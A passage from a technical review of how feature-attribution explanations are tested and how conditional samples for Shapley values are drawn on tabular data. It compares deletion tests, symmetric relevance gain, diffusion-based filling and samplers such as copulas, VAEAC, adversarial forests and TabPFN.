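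All of these figures come from images, where neighbouring pixels have nearly the same values and black is a common real value. Results may differ for tabular data. On census data with 12 features, the same researchers compared explanations for 256 people and found that joint marginal draws and the product of marginals gave almost identical results. They suggest that the features were only weakly dependent or that the model didn't capture the dependence. When dependence is weak, marginal and conditional sampling also give similar answers, so it should matter less whether the attribution method and the test use the same kind of sampling. The researchers didn't run deletion tests on the census data, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

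### Matching the form of the test as well

In the digit experiment, using the same replacement as the test didn't always give an attribution method a high score. One scoring rule gives each pixel the change caused by removing it alone. With the surrogate, this rule scored 0.426 in the surrogate's own deletion test, compared with 3.151 for Shapley values. The same rule scored higher, at 0.875, with joint marginal draws, even though they didn't match the test. When one pixel is missing, the surrogate can infer it from its neighbours, and the resulting scores are mostly noise. Shapley values also cover cases where most pixels are missing, as a deletion curve does.

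An attribution method can have more in common with a test than the replacement for removed features. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's version of faithfulness correlation removes one feature at a time and correlates the output changes with the attribution scores. Feature Ablation, a simple attribution method, also removes one feature at a time and uses the output changes as its scores. If both use the same replacement and signed changes, the correlation is 1 by construction, or undefined if all the changes are equal.

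Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They trained logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees on 32 datasets and explained up to five rows per class with Feature Ablation, Kernel SHAP and LIME. They did this separately for rows that all the models predicted correctly and rows that all of them got wrong. Feature Ablation replaced each removed value with the column's mean.

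The researchers grouped the results into ten bands by model performance. Across the bands and both groups of rows, the average score on Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's test ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 for Feature Ablation, 0.21 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. Pereira and colleagues attribute Feature Ablation's high scores to the similarity between the method and the test. Sampling noise may also have lowered the scores for Kernel SHAP, which used only 200 altered rows per explanation on tables with an average of 93 features.

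They suggest Selectivity, a form of deletion test, as a fairer comparison. The three methods almost tied on this test, and their averages never differed by more than 0.041 within a band. But Selectivity still partly matches Feature Ablation, because it also replaces features with a baseline and starts by removing the feature with the highest score. Feature Ablation had the best average in nine of the ten bands on the correctly predicted rows, though by small margins, and in only five on the wrongly predicted rows.

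Shapley values have a test of their own too. Shanklin and colleagues construct one for the Wells Fargo procedure, which puts the factors with the largest Shapley values in the refusal letter. Their test draws a random group of factors and replaces the applicant's values with those of the approved reference profile. It then correlates the drop in the risk score with the share of the letter's stated factors that were in the group. If there are m factors, a group of size s is drawn with probability proportional to

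1 / (s(m − s)).

With five factors, groups of one and groups of four each come up 30% of the time, and groups of two and groups of three each come up 20% of the time. The paper proves that this test ranks letters with the same number of reasons exactly as their average Shapley values do. The bank's procedure would therefore always get the best possible mark. The paper uses the construction to show the choices behind the procedure, and doesn't offer the mark as evidence that the reasons are good.

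One of its examples shows a problem that such a mark can hide. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a letter listing the top two reasons would give missed payments and recent inquiries. If the credit-use figure were wrong, correcting it would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. A test that removes one factor at a time would rank credit use and credit history first, even with the same reference profile.

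The four-feature model mentioned earlier gives the same result for three standard tests. Its output for the explained row is 20, and every removed feature takes the value 0. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The three attributions score as follows:

| Attribution | Squared error on single removals (lower is better) | Drop after removing the top two (higher is better) | Drop after keeping only the top two (lower is better) |
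|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 15 | 13 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 19 | 14 |

The first attribution has zero error because it copies the changes that the test measures, but it ranks last on the other two tests. Standardizing the replacement values would therefore remove only one source of disagreement between benchmarks.

Tests that use conditional sampling could also favour methods designed around the data distribution, because conditional draws follow that distribution too. Li and Ting (2026), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, define feature attribution to require that the data distribution support the explanation. They find that many existing methods fail this requirement and propose DFAX, which works directly from the data distribution. In their experiments, DFAX was more effective and efficient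 than the existing methods they compared it with. How strongly such a result supports a method like DFAX depends on the replacement values used in the test.

### Forty ways of hiding parts of a photograph

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, looked for a score that depends less on the replacement. They took 100 photographs from the ImageNet collection and divided each into patches of neighbouring pixels. They used four numbers of patches (from 25 to 5,000), five kinds of replacement and two versions of the same network, which makes 40 setups. The replacements were:

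- the average colour of the dataset
- the same area of a random training image, which is marginal sampling
- a colour drawn from the photograph itself
- a simple fill computed from the surrounding pixels
- a fill from a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images from noise

In each setup, they ranked several attribution methods and a random ordering twice, once by removing the most important patches first, as in the deletion test, and once by removing the least important first. The second order produces the same sets of patches as an insertion test, where a higher curve is better.

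The 40 setups produced 17 different rankings with the most important patches removed first and 23 with the least important removed first. Three of the methods show how large the changes were. They are Integrated Gradients, saliency, which uses the size of the model's gradient, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. From best to worst, they ranked:

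| Replacement | Most important removed first | Least important removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Random training image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency |

Changing either the replacement for removed features or the order of removal moves Integrated Gradients from first place to last, or from last to first. Blücher and colleagues note that someone could promote almost any method by choosing a setup that suits it.

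### Measuring the reliability of a replacement

To compare the replacements themselves, the researchers removed patches in random order and recorded the probability that the model still gave to its original class. They call this probability the reference-out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score. Its average over the whole removal, written R here, is the area under the deletion curve of a random attribution. They treat a high R as a sign that the model can still process the altered images reliably.

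Diffusion fills scored highest, and patches from random training images scored low. The kind of replacement affected R more than the number or shape of the patches or the choice of model, though the model also mattered. Two networks with the same architecture but different training reacted differently to patches of average colour, which a person could not have predicted by looking at the altered photographs. One network kept predicting the right class even when the patches covered much of the image.

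The researchers also compared the replacements with real omission. Vision transformers, a type of image model, can skip patches without needing a replacement. One such model had similar confidence and internal activations whether it skipped the patches or received diffusion fills. This is some evidence that diffusion fills work like missing information, at least for that model.

However, R doesn't separate the two effects of the sampling choice. With the lender's model f = x1 and the applicant at (1, 1), the average area over both removal orders is 0.50 with marginal draws and 0.725 with conditional draws. The marginal draws are less reliable by this standard, even though the model is correct on every possible row. Its output falls because income has changed and savings can't make up for it. A low R can therefore come from extrapolation error or from losing information that a conditional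 draw would have restored.

### Combining both removal orders

R also limits how well a method can do. Let A_most be the area under the curve when the most important features go first, and A_least the area when the least important go first. An attribution's improvement over random order is

R − A_most and A_least − R.

Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the improvement in the deletion test can't exceed R, and the improvement when the least important features are removed first can't exceed 1 − R. If a harsh replacement gives R = 0.2, a perfect ranking can gain at most 0.2 in the deletion test but up to 0.8 in the reverse order. Across the setups, the deletion test separated the methods more when R was high (a correlation of 0.88), and the reverse order separated them more when R was low (a correlation of −0.92).

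Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two improvements and call the sum the symmetric relevance gain:

SRG = A_least − A_most.

R cancels, and the best possible score is 1 for every replacement. A random attribution gets 0 on average.

This helps because both curves have exactly one point for each number of removed features. If a replacement lowers the model's output by h(k) whenever k features are missing, whichever features they are, it lowers the areas under both curves equally and leaves their difference unchanged. A replacement that damages photographs in proportion to the number of hidden patches behaves roughly like this.

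With SRG, the 40 setups produced only 7 different rankings, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across setups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for its two separate improvements. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two improvements, so a setup that lowered one almost always raised the other by a similar amount.

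*ICE* (2026), a framework for testing explanations of language models, compares the words an attribution selects with randomly selected words removed in the same way, to cancel the effects of unusual inputs. This can show whether an attribution does better or worse than chance, which can't be seen from a deletion score alone. But subtracting the same random baseline from every method's score can't change which method comes first, so it doesn't settle the disagreement when different replacements favour different methods.

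SRG also doesn't remove the advantage of attribution methods that use the same replacement as the test. Most of the methods in the 40 setups use gradients or relevance propagation rather than sampled replacements, so few could match the test. In a separate experiment with 25 patches, the researchers computed Shapley values with each of four replacements and tested each set with all four. The matching Shapley values had the best SRG in three of the tests and were 0.0015 below the best in the fourth. The worst mismatch lowered SRG by 0.036 to 0.072, depending on the test.

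These losses were smaller than some of the gaps between types of method. When the test filled in removed pixels from the surrounding ones, Shapley values computed with the same replacement scored 0.47, the worst of those computed with a different replacement scored 0.40, and LRP scored 0.35. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Shapley values beat LRP on these photographs, but it doesn't show which replacement is best for computing them.

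### Whether the symmetric score carries over to tables

The damage cancels between the two removal orders only if it depends mainly on how many features are missing, but in a table it can depend heavily on which features are missing. For example, redrawing total debt while keeping its parts makes the row impossible, whereas redrawing an unrelated column may do no harm. The two orders remove these columns at different stages, so the damage doesn't cancel.

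Combining the two deletion orders in SRG leaves the disagreement between marginal and conditional sampling unchanged, as the two-column examples show most clearly. With two features, reversing one ranking produces the other, so a ranking's SRG is its lead over the other ranking in the deletion test. For f = x1 + 2·x2 and the applicant at (1, 0.8), the ranking that puts savings first has an SRG of 0.30 with marginal draws and −0.24 with conditional draws.

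Extrapolation error doesn't cancel either. For the lender's model that equals x1 only for plausible rows, the right ranking led by 0.14 under marginal sampling, compared with 0.50 when the model was correct everywhere. SRG gives the same two leads.

On photographs, the deletion test separated methods better when the replacement left R high, probably because harsh replacements destroyed the prediction whatever the order of removal. Tables may reverse this relation. With f = x1, the two rankings differ by 0.50 when R is 0.50 but by only 0.05 when R is 0.725, because the conditional draws preserved the prediction whatever the order.

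Two-feature examples are an extreme case, and the effects might partly cancel in tables with more features. To find out, researchers would have to compute SRG on tables with correlated features, using both marginal and conditional draws, and check whether the rankings agree. They would also need models with known formulas, because two tests can agree on a wrong ranking. The artificial data in XAI-Bench would suit this, since its conditional draws are exact. The comparison should include both a perfect model and a trained one, so that a difference in what the two tests measure isn't mistaken for extrapolation error.

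### Filling the gaps with a diffusion model

*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer test, FUD, which tries to make the altered inputs realistic instead of correcting the scores afterwards. FUD keeps the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and fills the rest with noise. A diffusion model then turns the noise into a plausible image step by step, and the program restores the kept pixels after each step. During the last 5% of the steps, the program also pushes the fill away from the class that the classifier originally predicted. The tester removes more and more of the low-ranked pixels and tracks the classifier's confidence, which should stay high if the attribution is good.

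The push is meant to stop the diffusion model from drawing new evidence for the class. For example, if the kept pixels show a cat's ear, a realistic fill may well add the rest of the cat. But the push also means that FUD doesn't use ordinary conditional draws. Its target distribution is the conditional distribution of the fill divided by the model's probability for the original class, f(x), and then rescaled. If the sampler followed this exactly, the average output would be

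v(S) = 1 / E[1/f(X) | X_S = x_S],

which is the harmonic mean of the model's output instead of the ordinary mean.

The harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, which conditional sampling gives, and it can be much smaller. Suppose half of the plausible fills give the original class a probability of 99% and the other half 1%. Conditional sampling gives 50%, but the formula gives 2%. The two results are close when the outputs vary little. For the low-income applicant in the first loan example, removing savings gives 39% with conditional sampling and 38.7% with the formula. The program only approximates the formula, because it applies the push late and with a strength the researchers chose.

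Zhu and colleagues tested eleven attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two models. They checked how realistic the altered images were by using a detector to distinguish them from ordinary photographs, with a score of 0.5 being no better than chance. For one of the models, a ResNet-50, the detector scored 0.90 on images from the standard insertion and deletion tests and 0.69 on images from FUD. The FUD images were therefore much harder to detect, though the detector still did better than chance.

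The insertion test and FUD gave almost unrelated rankings of the eleven methods, with a rank correlation of −0.02 between their scores. The method with the best insertion score ranked tenth under FUD, and the method with the fifth-best insertion score ranked first.

The evidence that FUD's ranking is better is weaker. The researchers show that confidence falls more steadily as they remove pixels. For Integrated Gradients on the ResNet-50, steadiness increased from 0.22 to 0.69, on a measure that equals 1 when the curve never rises. A steadier fall means that the altered images cause fewer erratic predictions. But a poor ranking can also produce a steady fall if each step leaves the model with less of the original image. Checking the rankings would require a model whose important pixels are known in advance, which these experiments didn't include.

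FUD is also slow. With the 100 diffusion steps used in the experiments, sampling takes about 4 seconds per image, whereas setting pixels to zero takes almost no time. The researchers found that removing important pixels would make the push away from the class unstable, so FUD tests only the removal of unimportant ones and can't provide a symmetric score like SRG.

A version of FUD for tables would face a conflict between its two aims, which are to make replacements realistic and to make them uninformative. If the lender keeps savings at 1 and the correlation is 0.9, realistic incomes are close to 0.9, and these restore most of the score that the test was meant to remove. Lower incomes would restore less of the score, but they rarely occur with such savings. The conflict gets worse as the columns depend more strongly on each other.

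## Generating conditional samples for tabular data

The earlier examples used distributions that were known exactly. With real data, the tester has to estimate the distributions from a finite table, and errors in the estimates affect the test score.

### Why exact matches run out

The most direct method copies the removed values from past applicants who share the explained applicant's kept values. The average output converges to the conditional v(S) as the number of matches grows, but there are fewer matches with each additional column kept. Suppose the lender has 1,000 past applicants and sorts each column into ten bands of 100 applicants. If the columns are independent, about 100 people match on one kept column, 10 on two, 1 on three and 0.1 on four. More people match if the columns are related, but almost nobody does if the numbers are left unrounded. This is why matching on exact values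 could give all ten features the same score in the diabetes example.

The tester also needs many different conditional distributions. A table with d features has 2^d − 2 sets to condition on, excluding the full and empty sets. That is 30 for the lender's five columns and 16,382 for a table with 14. Exact Shapley values use all of these sets, while a deletion test uses d − 1, determined by the ranking. Faithfulness correlation needs only d, but each of them keeps every feature except one, so matches are rarest for these sets.

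Most tables also mix numbers with categories, and distance is harder to define between categories such as "renter" and "owner" than between two incomes.

### Weighting similar rows

Aas, Jullum and Løland dealt with the shortage of matches by including rows that are merely similar. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, call this the empirical method. It measures the distance D between the applicant and each past row on the kept columns, allowing for the columns' spreads and correlations and for how many of them there are. Each row then gets the weight

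exp(−D² / 2σ²),

where the bandwidth σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The tester takes the rows with the largest weights until they account for, say, 95% of the total. The applicant's kept values go into those rows, and v(S) is the weighted average of the model's outputs. The distance only works for numbers, so categories have to be encoded as numbers first.

The choice of σ matters a great deal. Take the lender's model f = x1 again, with a correlation of 0.9 between income and savings and an applicant at (1, 1). Keep savings and remove income. With unlimited data and no cut-off, the weighted average comes to 0.9 / (1 + σ²):

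| Bandwidth σ | v(S) with savings kept | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of savings | Lead of the right ranking in the deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first row is conditional sampling and the last is marginal sampling. A wide bandwidth includes rows that don't resemble the applicant, and once every row has equal weight, the kept values no longer affect the draw. An over-smooth sampler therefore approaches marginal sampling even though it is still labelled conditional. The growing lead in the last column, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of a better test, comes with more implausible rows. At σ = 2, 29% of the completed rows fall outside the band that contains nearly all real applicants, compared with 38% under marginal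 sampling.

When the bandwidth is narrow, by contrast, few rows get much weight. With 1,000 past applicants and σ = 0.1, the weighted rows for this applicant carry about as much information as 86 equally weighted ones, barely more than the 76 draws needed earlier to tell the two rankings apart. For someone whose savings are three standard deviations above average, they are equivalent to fewer than two. Keeping more columns also lowers this number quickly. For an applicant who is average on everything, it drops from about 140 with one kept column to 6 with four independent ones.

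### The multivariate normal distribution

A tester who assumes a distribution for the whole table can use every row to fit it. If the columns follow a multivariate normal distribution, the removed features are also normal once the kept ones are known. Write 1 for the removed features and 2 for the kept ones. The conditional distribution has

mean = μ1 + Σ12 Σ22⁻¹ (x2 − μ2)

covariance = Σ11 − Σ12 Σ22⁻¹ Σ21,

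where μ holds the column means, Σ11 and Σ22 hold the covariances within each group, and Σ12 and Σ21 hold those between the groups. The tester estimates all of these once from the training data and can then condition on any set.

For example, suppose income, savings and loan amount each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Income has a correlation of 0.9 with savings and 0.6 with loan amount, and savings and loan amount have a correlation of 0.5. If the tester removes income, Σ12 is (0.9, 0.6), and multiplying it by Σ22⁻¹ gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. An applicant with savings of 1 and a loan amount of 2 then has an expected income of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The conditional variance is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.16, so the tester draws replacement incomes from a normal distribution with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.4.

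The XAI-Bench paper by Liu and colleagues has a plus sign in the covariance formula where there should be a minus. With a plus, the variance here would be 1.84, which is larger than the variance of income among all applicants. That can't be right, because knowing more about someone can't make a normally distributed income less certain. The mistake would be easy to miss in code because it doesn't change the mean, so a linear model's average output would still be right. But tests that average absolute changes would be very wrong. For f = x1 and the applicant at (1, 1), the average absolute change from removing income would be 1.08 instead of 0.36.

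The normality assumption fails for many ordinary columns. A normal distribution fitted to the number of missed payments will produce values such as −0.4, and one fitted to skewed incomes will produce negative incomes, so the conditional sampler also creates implausible rows.

### The Gaussian copula

The Gaussian copula keeps each column's real distribution and uses the normal distribution only for the dependence between columns. It works in three steps:

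1. Convert each value to its percentile within its column, and then to the normal score with the same percentile.
2. Apply the conditional formula above to the scores, and draw scores for the removed features.
3. Convert each drawn score back to the value at that percentile of the real column.

An applicant at the 84th percentile of savings has a score of 1. If the correlation between the savings and income scores is 0.9, a typical draw for the income score is 0.9, which is the 82nd percentile. The replacement is then the income at the 82nd percentile of the lender's data, and it can be negative only if the data contains negative incomes.

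A Gaussian copula can still misrepresent the form of the dependence. For example, it can't represent a case where low incomes and low savings are closely related but high ones hardly are, as might happen in real data. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, fitted a Gaussian copula to simulated data in which two features depended on each other most strongly at low values. The method's 95% confidence intervals for the importance of these two features contained the true values only 80% and 88% of the time, compared with 85% to 95% for the three independent features.

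Gnasso also proves that the error from a wrong copula is at most a constant times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true copula and the best one of the assumed type. Vine copulas, which build the dependence from many two-column pieces, can reduce that divergence. They need a lot of computation for wide tables, because the number of pieces grows with the square of the number of columns.

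### Trees, autoencoders and adversarial forests

Three other samplers learn the dependence without assuming a formula for it, and all three accept categories.

Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020) use conditional inference trees. For each set S, they grow a tree that predicts the removed features from the kept ones. At each step they use a significance test to choose which kept feature to split on, and they stop splitting when no feature passes. To explain an applicant, the tester finds the leaf that the applicant's kept values lead to and copies values for the removed features from training rows in that leaf.

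The method samples from the same distribution for everyone in a leaf. If the tree for savings splits only once, at the average, the applicant with savings of 1 is given incomes drawn from all above-average savers, whose mean is 0.72 instead of 0.90. If there are too few data for any split to pass the test, the tree has a single leaf and the method becomes joint marginal sampling. The other weakness is that every set of features needs its own tree.

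A variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning, or VAEAC, uses one neural network for all sets of removed features. During training, the program hides random features in each row, and the network learns a probability distribution for the hidden values. The tester later hides the removed features and samples their values from the distribution the network predicts. Training can take a long time. Olsen and colleagues trained a VAEAC for 200 passes through the data in their simulations but 40,000 on one real dataset, where the whole computation took almost 12 hours of processor time.

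Adversarial random forests also need only one fit. Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, use them inside an importance test called cARFi. The procedure starts by shuffling each column separately, which gives fake rows with no dependence between columns. A random forest then learns to tell real rows from fake ones, and it can only do so by splitting where the columns depend on each other. If it is right more than half the time, the program makes better fakes by sampling within the forest's leaves, and trains a new forest on those. It stops when the forest does no better than a coin toss. By then the features should be roughly independent within each leaf, so the density of a row x is

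p(x) = Σ_l π_l × Π_j p_lj(x_j),

where π_l is the share of real rows in leaf l and p_lj is the distribution of feature j within it.

To condition on the kept features, the program gives more weight to the leaves where their values are common. Suppose two leaves each hold half of the applicants, and 90% of applicants in the first leaf and 10% in the second have low savings. For someone with low savings, the weight of the first leaf rises from 50% to 90%. The program picks a leaf using these weights and draws a value for each removed feature separately from that leaf.

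The method's results depend on the minimum number of rows in a leaf. With a single leaf containing every row, the method would sample from the product of marginals. With tiny leaves, the draws hardly vary and may stay close to the original value, so removing a feature appears to have no effect. Blesch and colleagues saw both problems in simulations with minimum sizes from 2 to 100. With large leaves, the tests produced slightly too many false findings of importance, and with small leaves, they missed real effects more often. A minimum of 20 kept the rate of false findings at the intended 5%. They present the setting as a way to move between conditional and marginal importance, which is reasonable if anyone reporting a score also reports the minimum leaf size.

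### How sampler error enters a test score

Drawing more samples reduces random error but can't correct a wrong distribution. If a test uses the average of the model's outputs directly, as a deletion curve does, the random error makes the score noisy but not biased.

Squaring the change makes the estimate too high on average, because random errors no longer cancel out. Gnasso shows that if the true average is v(S) and the tester estimates it from B draws, the expected estimate of the squared change (f(x) − v(S))² is too high by the conditional variance of the output divided by B. With f = x1 and the applicant at (1, 1), the true squared change from removing income is 0.01 under conditional sampling, but the expected estimate from 20 draws is 0.01 + 0.19/20 = 0.0195, almost double. Under marginal sampling, the true value is 1 and the expected estimate from 20 draws is 1.05, which is only 5%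 too high.

The remedy is to split the draws into two batches, compute the change f(x) − v(S) from each, and multiply the two changes instead of squaring one. This needs no extra draws, and the random errors in the two changes cancel on average because they are independent.

Strong correlation between features can make confidence intervals too narrow even when the assumed distribution is right. In another of Gnasso's simulations, the data were normal and the fitted copula was of the correct type. At a correlation of 0.9 between two features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance only 73% and 68% of the time, and more data didn't help. The estimates converged on the right values, but the standard errors were too small. Gnasso suggests treating strongly correlated features as one group, or computing the standard errors by resampling.

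Sampler error also varies across rows. In *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, Olsen (2023) looked at individual predictions from one of the simulations in the 2023 comparison. The same rows had large errors under every estimator, and these rows were the farthest from the centre of the training data. Most of the estimators still found the influential features for the rows Olsen examined, so a feature ranking may be reliable even when the exact scores aren't. For the lender, the least reliable scores would belong to the most unusual applicants, for whom marginal sampling also produces the most implausible rows.

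### Checking the draws on real data

Nobody knows the true conditional distribution of a real table, but each held-out row contains one genuine draw from it, namely the values that the tester is about to remove. Frye and colleagues used this to define a score called MSEv. It takes the squared difference between the model's actual prediction and the estimated v(S), and averages it over held-out rows and sets:

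MSEv = average of (f(x) − v̂(S))².

MSEv is lowest when v̂(S) is the true conditional average. For f = x1 with a correlation of 0.9, a correct sampler scores 0.095. The weighted-rows method scores 0.11 with σ = 0.5 and 0.35 with σ = 2, and marginal sampling scores 0.50. MSEv can therefore detect a sampler that has become too close to marginal sampling.

Olsen and colleagues point out two drawbacks of MSEv. Its lowest possible value isn't zero and is unknown for real data, so we can use it to rank samplers but not to tell how good the best one is. It also measures error in v(S) rather than in the Shapley values, in which errors for different sets may cancel. In their simulations, though, samplers with a low MSEv nearly always produced accurate Shapley values.

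Another limitation of MSEv is that it depends only on averages, so a sampler that always returned the mean income of similar savers would get a perfect score on this linear model. An attribution test based on absolute changes also needs draws with the right spread. The spread can be checked by testing whether the true removed value falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the draws 90% of the time. This check must be done separately for different kinds of applicant, because marginal draws pass it over the whole population, but among people whose savings are two standard deviations above average, only 36% of true incomes fall within the marginal range.

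A tester can also check the draws with a classifier, as Zhu and colleagues did with their altered photographs. If the draws are right, the classifier can't distinguish completed rows from real ones. A sampler that returned the original values would also pass, so the tester should check that the draws vary. For tables with logical constraints, a simpler check is to count the rows that violate them.

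### Which estimator suits which data

Olsen and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, *A comparative study of methods for estimating model-agnostic Shapley value explanations* (2024). Besides the samplers above, they included methods that estimate the average output without drawing replacement values. Separate regression trains a new model for each set S to predict f(x) from the kept features alone, while surrogate regression trains one model for all sets.

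The simulations, whose design Olsen and Christensen later reused, had eight normally distributed columns, 1,000 training rows and 250 predictions to explain. They measured errors against exact conditional Shapley values. The models being explained ranged from a plain linear regression to additive models with curved interaction terms, and the samplers made 250 draws for each set.

Marginal sampling did well when the columns were independent but was often the worst method when they were strongly correlated. The normal distribution and the copula were the most accurate in most settings with correlation, as expected on normal data. On data from the Burr distribution, which is skewed and heavy-tailed, a sampler that assumed that distribution was the most accurate, the autoencoder was generally second, and the normal distribution did worse. Trees and autoencoders were the best alternatives at low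 and moderate correlation, and separate regression improved at high correlation.

Results on real data were less favourable to the normal distribution. The table gives MSEv, where lower is better, for four datasets: size and weight measurements of abalone, diabetes records, chemical measurements of red wine, and census records that contain both numbers and categories.

| Estimator | Abalone (7 columns) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Census (14) |
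|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Weighted similar rows | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Normal distribution | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Conditional trees | 1.393 | 0.158 | 0.102 | – |
| Autoencoder (VAEAC) | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Best separate regression | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |

The abalone columns have an average correlation of 0.89, and ignoring the dependence between them did far worse than any other method in the table. The gaps are smaller on the other three datasets. Some entries for the census data are blank because three of the methods couldn't handle its categories, and growing a tree for each of the 16,382 sets of features would have taken too long.

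The best separate regression was usually of the same kind as the model being explained. A random forest did best for the wine model, which was itself a random forest, and boosted trees did best for the boosted-tree model on the census data. This makes sense because the regression has to learn averages of the model's output, and averages of a jagged function are usually jagged too. However, the researchers tuned many of the regressions but left the samplers at their default settings, which they acknowledge gave the regressions an unfair advantage.

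Their advice comes down to roughly this:

- If the columns are nearly independent, use marginal sampling, which is the simplest.
- If the data look close to normal, or can be transformed to look that way, use the normal distribution. The copula is safer when individual columns are skewed.
- If the distribution is unknown or the table has categories, use an autoencoder, conditional trees or separate regression. For regression, pick a type that resembles the model being explained.
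- If there are too many columns to fit a model for every set, use a method that needs one fit for all sets, or put related columns into groups.

Speed depends on how many predictions need explaining. In one simulation, explaining 250 predictions with samples from a normal distribution took 37 minutes of processor time, almost all of it spent on nearly 16 million runs of the model. A regression took about 100 seconds to train and then half a second to explain all 250 predictions.

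These timings don't reflect two advantages of samplers for attribution tests. A sampler's draws don't depend on the model, so a tester can reuse them to compare several models on the same rows. Samplers also supply individual outputs, which a test based on absolute changes needs and a regression that returns only the average output can't provide.

### TabPFN

Separate regression was accurate but slow, because it requires training new models for every set of features. Olsen and Christensen avoided this training by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN takes labelled and unlabelled rows and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without changing its weights. To estimate v(S) for each set S, the researchers gave TabPFN only the kept columns, with the outputs of the model being explained as the labels.

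In the simulations with correlated normal data, TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods, though the samplers that assumed normal data still beat it. On real data, they reused the datasets, models and data splits of the 2023 comparison. The TabPFN figures below are ranges over six configurations, made up of three versions of the network that each averaged either one or eight passes:

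| Data | Model being explained | Best earlier MSEv | TabPFN's MSEv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numbers only | smooth regression | 1.169 | 1.135–1.138 |
| Abalone, with sex | smooth regression | 1.180 | 1.142–1.148 |
| Diabetes | smooth regression | 0.126 | 0.125–0.126 |
| Wine | random forest | 0.071 | 0.129–0.145 |
| Census | boosted trees | 0.026 | 0.029–0.030 |

TabPFN won or tied on the three smooth models and lost on the two tree-based ones. Olsen and Christensen describe both losses as slight, which is fair for the census data but not for wine. Marginal sampling, which ignores the dependence between features, scored 0.145 on wine, and four of the six TabPFN configurations did little or no better. The two that reached 0.129 and 0.130 used the version with additional training on real datasets, which may have included the wine data. Olsen and Christensen expect any overlap to matter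 little, since TabPFN was predicting the forest's output and not the wine's quality. But a good model's output resembles the quality score, so the overlap could have helped.

TabPFN took much less time than the earlier methods, although it ran on a GPU and they ran on CPUs. On the abalone data with the sex column, the autoencoder took almost 12 hours and TabPFN took about 4 minutes with eight passes. On the census data, boosted trees took 35 days, while TabPFN took about three days with eight passes and 11 hours with one. A single pass was almost as accurate as eight.

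Using TabPFN as a surrogate for all sets at once worked less well. The simplest version gave it the full table and marked the removed columns of the explained row as missing. One configuration scored 5.07 this way on the numerical abalone data, more than four times its score with separate regression. Olsen and Christensen think that the artificial tables used in pretraining rarely had whole columns missing. Adding rows with the same columns missing helped a lot, but it slowed the predictions and ran into TabPFN's limit of 50,000 rows.

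### What SHAP, shapr and shapiq do by default

Most people who compute Shapley values get marginal ones. *shapr* reviews the main packages in Python and R and finds that almost all of them offer only these. The SHAP library's "path-dependent" option for tree models is a partial exception. It follows both branches wherever a tree splits on a removed feature, and weights them by the share of training rows that took each one. This is meant to approximate conditional values, but *shapr* warns that the result is often severely biased. According to Gnasso, recent releases of SHAP default to the "interventional" option for trees, which uses marginal sampling.

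The shapr package computes conditional values by default. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2026) document version 1.1.0, released in September 2026, in *Prediction Explanation with Dependence-Aware Shapley Values*. This version has all the samplers described above, including adversarial random forests, as well as both kinds of regression and a method for tables with only categorical features. It also plots MSEv for several estimators together and compares an autoencoder's draws with the real data. An example for the previous version, 1.0.8, uses the weighted-rows method, whose default bandwidth is 0.1, and makes 1,000 draws per set. Older studies had fewer choices. According to the changelog from Norsk Regnesentral, the Norwegian institute behind the package, conditional trees were added in 2021, and the autoencoder and the regressions were added in version 1.0.0, in late 2024.

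In shapiq, another Python library, users have to request conditional sampling. The option, described in shapiq's *Conditional Data Imputation*, trains a gradient-boosting model for each feature and draws replacements from a neighbourhood whose size the user sets. As with the bandwidth, a neighbourhood that is too large would bring the result close to marginal sampling. By default, the library's marginal sampler makes 100 draws, each copying all removed values from one row. According to shapiq's documentation, changing one setting makes the sampler draw each feature separately, which gives the product of marginals. Two people who report "marginal Shapley values" from the same library may therefore have used different value functions.

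## Replacing sampling with surrogate models or retraining

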